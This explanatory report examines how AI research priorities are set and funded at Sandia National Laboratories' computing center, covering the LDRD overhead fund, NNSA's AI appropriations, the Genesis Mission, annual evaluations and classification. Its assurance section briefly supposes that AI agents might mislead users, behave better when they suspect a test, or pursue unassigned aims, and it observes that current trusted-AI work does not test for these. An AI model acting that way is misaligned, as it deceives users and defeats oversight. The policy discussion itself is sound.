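All LDRD money comes from sponsors. Weapons money can go into LDRD only if the research supports DOE's national security mission, and similar conditions apply to money from Homeland Security and nuclear site cleanup. DOE's accountants do not class LDRD as "independent research and development", a term for research that contractors do on their own account. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory, Plant, and Site Directed Research and Development* (2022) explains that this is because the laboratory contract requires LDRD.

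Sponsors do not choose the research questions, however. The Defense Department pays roughly $71 million a year into Sandia's fund but cannot reserve that money for projects it prefers. Sandia may not use LDRD money to supplement a task that a sponsor already pays for, and NNSA cannot cut the fund below its legal minimum to get more program work done.

A CCR researcher with an idea that no program has asked for can get started by convincing people inside the laboratory to fund it. This matters for AI because a federal program can take years to appear. HAANA was under way in 2015, more than a decade before NNSA requested a separate AI subprogram within ASC. LDRD gives researchers a good deal of freedom from individual sponsors but much less from Sandia's managers and its national security mission, so it would be a poor source of money for AI research with no plausible national security use.

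### The argument over the "tax"

Members of Congress have objected to LDRD because it takes money from programs they meant to fund. The Department of Energy (DOE) reprints several of their complaints. In its report on the 2001 budget, the House Appropriations Committee called the charge a tax and said it put LDRD in a "completely protected funding category". The committee wanted DOE to request the money openly, program by program. House and Senate negotiators instead allowed the laboratories to charge 6 percent for LDRD, up from 4 percent.

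The committee returned to the subject in its report on the 2004 budget, complaining that laboratory directors could pool defense and civilian money, which Congress appropriates separately. It also doubted that money from other agencies was going to purposes their own appropriations allowed. When the committee's investigators asked, only a little more than half of those agencies could reliably certify that their money was being used this way. Most signed DOE's paperwork anyway because they saw no real alternative.

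DOE now tells outside sponsors how much LDRD will cost them, and the energy secretary affirms each year that the research benefits their programs. The affirmation relies partly on acknowledgments the agencies make by agreeing to fund the work, which is very close to the arrangement the committee criticized.

The laboratories also check whether each group of sponsors gets at least as much relevant research as it paid for, and they found that every group did in 2025. The test is easy to pass because they run it themselves and one project can count as relevant to defense, civilian and homeland security sponsors at once.

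Sandia defends LDRD mainly by arguing that it produces more than its share of results. LDRD accounted for about 5 percent of the laboratory's costs in 2025, but Sandia credits it with 33 percent of peer-reviewed publications and 38 percent of patents. In *Eight wins for Sandia at the 2025 R&D 100 Awards*, the laboratory traces six of seven award-winning inventions to LDRD and describes the program as seed money for ideas that sponsors may later fund.

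Comparing LDRD with Sandia's total costs makes the program look more productive than it is, because much of Sandia's budget goes to engineering, security and running the sites, which are not expected to produce many papers. Comparing LDRD with Sandia's other research spending would be fairer.

The evidence that LDRD helps recruitment is more persuasive. In 2025, 278 of Sandia's 486 postdoctoral researchers charged at least a tenth of their time to LDRD. Of the 36 who moved into permanent jobs, 19 had charged that much the year before. Some would surely have come to Sandia anyway, but a weapons laboratory that wants AI researchers has to offer them some work they can choose and publish.

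## How AI priorities are set inside a weapons laboratory

Setting a priority for AI research can mean choosing the problem, paying for the work or judging the result. At Sandia, different people often do these things, so no single office is in charge of CCR's AI research.

| AI work | Who chooses the problem | Who pays | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons simulation (ASC) | NNSA managers and the three weapons laboratories | NNSA | NNSA managers |
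| Open computing research (ASCR) | Researchers, within topics the program announces | Office of Science | The program and outside scientists |
| Genesis Mission | DOE names the challenges, and teams propose projects | DOE | DOE |
| Laboratory research fund (LDRD) | Sandia's researchers and managers | All sponsors, through overhead | Sandia, while NNSA grades the program |
| Work for other agencies | The agency | The agency | The agency |

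Congress and the White House set the funding for most of these rows. Since 2025, they have also earmarked money specifically for AI.

### What Congress bought for $115 million

Congress made its most direct decision about AI at the weapons laboratories in the 2025 budget reconciliation law, which gave NNSA $115 million "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI". That was about 3 percent of the $3.885 billion NNSA got from the law, according to the Department of Energy, while the warhead for a sea-launched cruise missile got $400 million.

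Congress paid for AI and let NNSA choose which problems to work on. NNSA started a set of pilot projects called AI for Nuclear Security. The $115 million most likely paid for their first year, because the 2027 request would pay for the second and ASC's AI subprogram had no regular appropriation in 2026.

This one-time money makes the trend in weapons AI funding hard to read. The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which adds up AI spending across the department, puts weapons AI funding at $118.3 million in 2025, $219.8 million in 2026 and $161.6 million in the 2027 request. The request is lower than the 2026 figure, but if that figure includes the one-time $115 million, regular funding in 2026 was only about $105 million, and NNSA is asking to increase it by more than half.

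Sandia got about a quarter of ASC's money in 2026. The same share of the $115 million would be roughly $28 million.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported that DOE leads the mission and that the goal is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. Trump ordered DOE to build a shared platform from federal scientific data, supercomputers and the laboratories' other facilities. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, runs the effort, so it comes to Sandia from the department's science side rather than its weapons program.

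The Department of Energy (DOE) picked the general problems, and teams then proposed projects. ANS's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) covers the challenges, which DOE published in February 2026. They include self-running laboratories, the discovery of quantum algorithms and American microelectronics, all close to work Sandia does. DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports that the merit review in July selected 278 projects, 168 led by universities and 87 by national laboratories.

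Los Alamos and Sandia together lead 13 Genesis Mission projects, on subjects that include fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*. That is about an even share for two of the 16 participating national laboratories, which lead 87 projects in all. DOE's announcement does not divide the 13 between the two laboratories or mention CCR. The center's specialists could well be working on projects that other parts of Sandia lead, since a fusion group that wants to use AI needs people who understand the algorithms.

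Sandia's share is probably modest. DOE originally offered $293 million and had 297 projects by October, an average of about $1 million each. Most must be smaller than that, because a single nuclear energy project gets $60 million over three years. If Sandia led 12 projects of average size, they would be worth about $12 million in total, compared with $213.5 million from ASC in 2026 alone.

Larger awards followed in October, when the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) listed 12 "Phase II" projects totaling $159 million, or about $13 million each. Six universities, a fusion company, Fermilab and Lawrence Berkeley lead nine of them. Fermilab's team will use AI to design chips that can survive in space and under heavy radiation. Sandia's RAD-EDGE project covers a similar subject, so expertise in a field does not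 guarantee that Sandia will lead DOE's work on it.

Some scientists worry that Genesis is taking money from other research. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting funds to it, according to Zhang. The budget request gives the worry some basis, even if no one has moved money between accounts. *DOE's FY27 Budget Request*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the request would cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 15 percent. The office's AI spending would stay at about $370 million, and DOE says it coordinates all of the office's AI research under Genesis.

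A CCR mathematician seeking ASCR money therefore has a good reason to propose work that is useful to Genesis, even if nobody at NNSA asks for it.

### The proposed Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum

DOE's 2027 budget request includes $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which is 61 percent of all the AI money in the request. Without the new office, DOE's AI total would be $769 million, 13 percent less than in 2026.

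The office would pay for seven new supercomputers at the national laboratories, according to FAS. DOE would take the money from hydrogen projects that Congress funded in the 2021 infrastructure law. The office would also coordinate AI and quantum research among the government, the laboratories and industry. It would not set deliverables for ASC, but if it controlled time on the seven AI machines, it would strongly influence which projects could go ahead.

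Congress has not agreed to any of this. Appropriators were already tired of DOE's reorganizations when the request came out, and FAS thought they might keep the old accounts and leave DOE to move the money internally. Until Congress passes a full-year budget, CCR's researchers can't count on the office for money or computer time.

### AI in the annual evaluation

NNSA also influences Sandia's priorities through the plan it uses to grade the laboratory each year. The fiscal 2025 plan had no objective for AI, but NNSA still praised Sandia's investments in AI, a strategy that used AI to speed up the laboratory's missions, and the use of AI to sort supplies, automate reports and administer subcontracts. It also credited NTESS with a smooth change of laboratory director that maintained momentum on AI.

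NNSA put AI into Livermore's fiscal 2026 plan, where one of the three science objectives includes the "exploration, expansion, and implementation of artificial intelligence applications". Sandia's 2026 plan probably has the same phrase, because NNSA reuses wording across plans. The weapons objectives in Livermore's 2026 plan match those in Sandia's 2025 plan almost word for word.

A less visible change in wording could matter more to CCR. Sandia's 2025 plan called for discretionary research, such as LDRD, that fit the laboratory's own strategy and supported DOE and NNSA priorities. Livermore's 2026 plan calls only for alignment with DOE and NNSA priorities. If Sandia's current plan has the same wording, its managers have a weaker case for funding AI ideas that DOE and NNSA don't yet want, which are the ideas LDRD suits best.

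The financial incentive is small, though. NNSA's 2026 template ties 10 percent of the award fee to science and technology, down from 15 percent at Sandia the year before. Ten percent of a fee pool the size of Sandia's in 2025 would be about $1.1 million for all science and technology, of which AI is only a part.

Sandia's leaders emphasized trusted AI, while NNSA's praise was entirely for investing in AI and using it faster. The two aims are compatible, but a laboratory can adopt AI quickly without learning much about when to trust it.

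### Does the weapons mission decide the agenda?

There is a simple argument that it does:

1. Most of Sandia's money is for nuclear weapons.
2. Sponsors define what the laboratory has to deliver.
3. Therefore CCR's AI research follows the needs of the weapons program.

Sandia's critics emphasize how much of its funding goes to nuclear weapons. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Sandia National Laboratories FY 2026 Congressional Budget Request* (2025) is a chart showing a $4.7 billion request, with 65.7 percent for nuclear weapons and 0.87 percent for science programs. (The chart also labels the weapons share as $2.8 billion, which would be only 60 percent.) Gibson puts weapons at 55.3 percent of the actual 2026 budget, which is lower but still a majority.

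CCR does more open research than most of Sandia, but the AI budget suggests that weapons money matters a lot to the center as well as to the laboratory as a whole. If Sandia received the same shares of DOE's 2027 AI money as it would of ASC and ASCR overall, it would get about $43 million from the weapons side and $2 million from ASCR. This is a rough estimate, since not all weapons AI money goes through ASC and not all of Sandia's share would go to CCR. The estimate would have to be off by more than a factor of ten for ASCR's amount to be larger.

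The laboratory's own research fund, LDRD, could come closer to the $43 million. Sandia would match that amount if it put about 16 percent of its 2025 LDRD spending into AI, which is plausible.

Sponsors' control over deliverables also varies. It is strongest in ASC and in work for other agencies, weaker in ASCR and weakest in LDRD.

Even when the weapons program funds research, its needs do not fully determine that research. A method developed in weapons work for estimating a model's errors can be just as useful in designing aircraft. Sometimes the laboratory's research comes first, as it did with HAANA. DARPA was interested in scramjets, and the Genesis projects at Sandia and Los Alamos include work on fusion and critical minerals.

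The argument is much stronger if "national security" replaces "nuclear weapons". In Nuclear Watch New Mexico's chart, weapons, nonproliferation and work for other agencies add up to 97.6 percent of the request. Some of this agency work may be civilian, and Gibson gives DOE's non-NNSA programs a somewhat bigger share than the chart does, but there is very little room for AI research with no security use, even in LDRD.

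The weapons program also strongly influences what happens to an idea after it works. When a three-year LDRD project ends, the work needs a new sponsor, and ASC is Sandia's largest computing sponsor. Researchers who know this will probably think about ASC when they write the original proposal, even if no one tells them to.

*What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, by another watchdog group, Tri-Valley CAREs, accuses that laboratory of "aggressively using every available tool" to advance weapons science without underground tests, and names explosives, subcritical experiments and lasers. It discusses AI separately, under a heading that runs from "Infrastructure Decisions to Shaping Federal Policy". The last phrase suggests that laboratories advise the government on AI as well as taking its orders. If Sandia's experts help NNSA decide what AI can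 do for weapons, they partly determine what work they will later be assigned.

### Evidence that a model can be trusted

The weapons mission has shaped research most clearly in AI assurance, the work of showing that an AI system is reliable enough for its job, though its influence is also hardest to judge there. Sandia is responsible for quality assurance on every US nuclear weapon, according to NNSA's *Sandia National Laboratories*, so its engineers would have to ask for evidence of a neural network's reliability even if nobody else did.

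Take a network that imitates a slow simulation. Let *y* be what really happens to a component under conditions *x*, *f*(*x*) the simulation's prediction and *g*(*x*) the network's. Then

|*y* − *g*(*x*)| ≤ |*y* − *f*(*x*)| + |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)|

When a neural network is trained to copy a simulation, its error is at most the simulation's own error plus the error in copying it. Engineers can measure the copying error by running the simulation a few more times. Measuring the simulation's own error requires experiments, and engineers can't perform the most relevant one, a nuclear test of a complete warhead.

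This leads researchers to study how quickly the copying error grows as conditions move away from the training data, which simulation a team should run next if it can run only a few, and whether a range that should contain the right answer 95 percent of the time actually does. Companies that use AI in engineering need these answers too. The problems also suit CCR, which had experts in uncertainty quantification long before the current interest in AI.

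ASCR shares some of these goals. Its 2027 plans include methods to benchmark, verify and validate new AI capabilities, and AI that can generate hypotheses and reason about them. This work could let CCR study a wider range of systems than a weapons code requires.

The questions that weapons simulation leaves out are mostly about the goals and behavior of general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and the agents built on them. An agent might mislead its user, behave better when it suspects a test, or pursue an aim that nobody gave it. A network that predicts the stress in a metal bracket can be badly wrong, but it can't do any of these things, and error bars don't help detect them. The trusted-AI projects that Sandia highlights don't address these questions either. Laura Matzen's experiment examined whether people trust an algorithm for good reasons, and Jaideep Ray's project dealt with getting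 reliable numbers from photographs.

NNSA does fund one kind of research on what AI systems might do. Its nonproliferation budget includes a framework for assessing how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability, which the Department of Energy places in a subprogram called Nuclear Threat Science. This research is about misuse, meaning what a person could achieve with an AI system's help, and not about whether the system has goals of its own. Sandia supported NNSA's Office of Nuclear Threat Science in 2025, but the work NNSA credited was validation, advice to the Defense Department and assessments of nuclear materials. There is no good evidence that CCR tests chatbots for this program.

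The gap may become harder for sponsors to ignore. The Department of Energy announced in July that Genesis gives its research teams agent software and commercial AI models. Once an agent chooses which simulations to run and writes up the results, an engineer has to know whether the agent followed instructions, as well as how accurate the simulations are. NNSA plans to "harden" and validate its AI pilots in 2027 and could include tests of whether agents follow instructions, but it has not committed to them in its budget request.

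The annual grade gives Sandia little extra reason to push for such tests. In its unredacted comments on AI for 2025, NNSA did not credit the laboratory with determining whether any model was trustworthy.

### What classification does to publication

Nuclear weapon designs are classified, so a CCR researcher who develops an AI method for weapons has to separate the method from its use, usually by publishing the mathematics with a harmless example and keeping the weapon results secret. A trained model can be harder to separate. If it was trained on classified simulations, someone might be able to recover some of that information from it, so the model may need the same protection as the data.

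Sandia's publications are a biased guide to its AI research because open work funded by ASCR and LDRD produces papers, while a successful weapons model may produce only a classified report. Anyone who judged CCR by its papers would probably underestimate how much of its AI work serves the weapons program, and could also miss classified research on the behavior of general-purpose systems, if there is any.

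NNSA withholds some information about Sandia for reasons other than classification. Its public evaluation of the lab for 2025 leaves most of the science section readable but blacks out the summary of the weapons work and the findings on three of the seven weapons objectives. NNSA cited an exemption for information that could endanger someone's safety.

Secrecy is a particular problem for assurance because outside criticism is one of the best ways to find out that an error estimate is wrong. Any statistician can look for flaws in a method that CCR publishes, but when an engineer applies the method to a warhead component, only people with the right clearances can check the result. Many of them work for the three laboratories that build and use the models.
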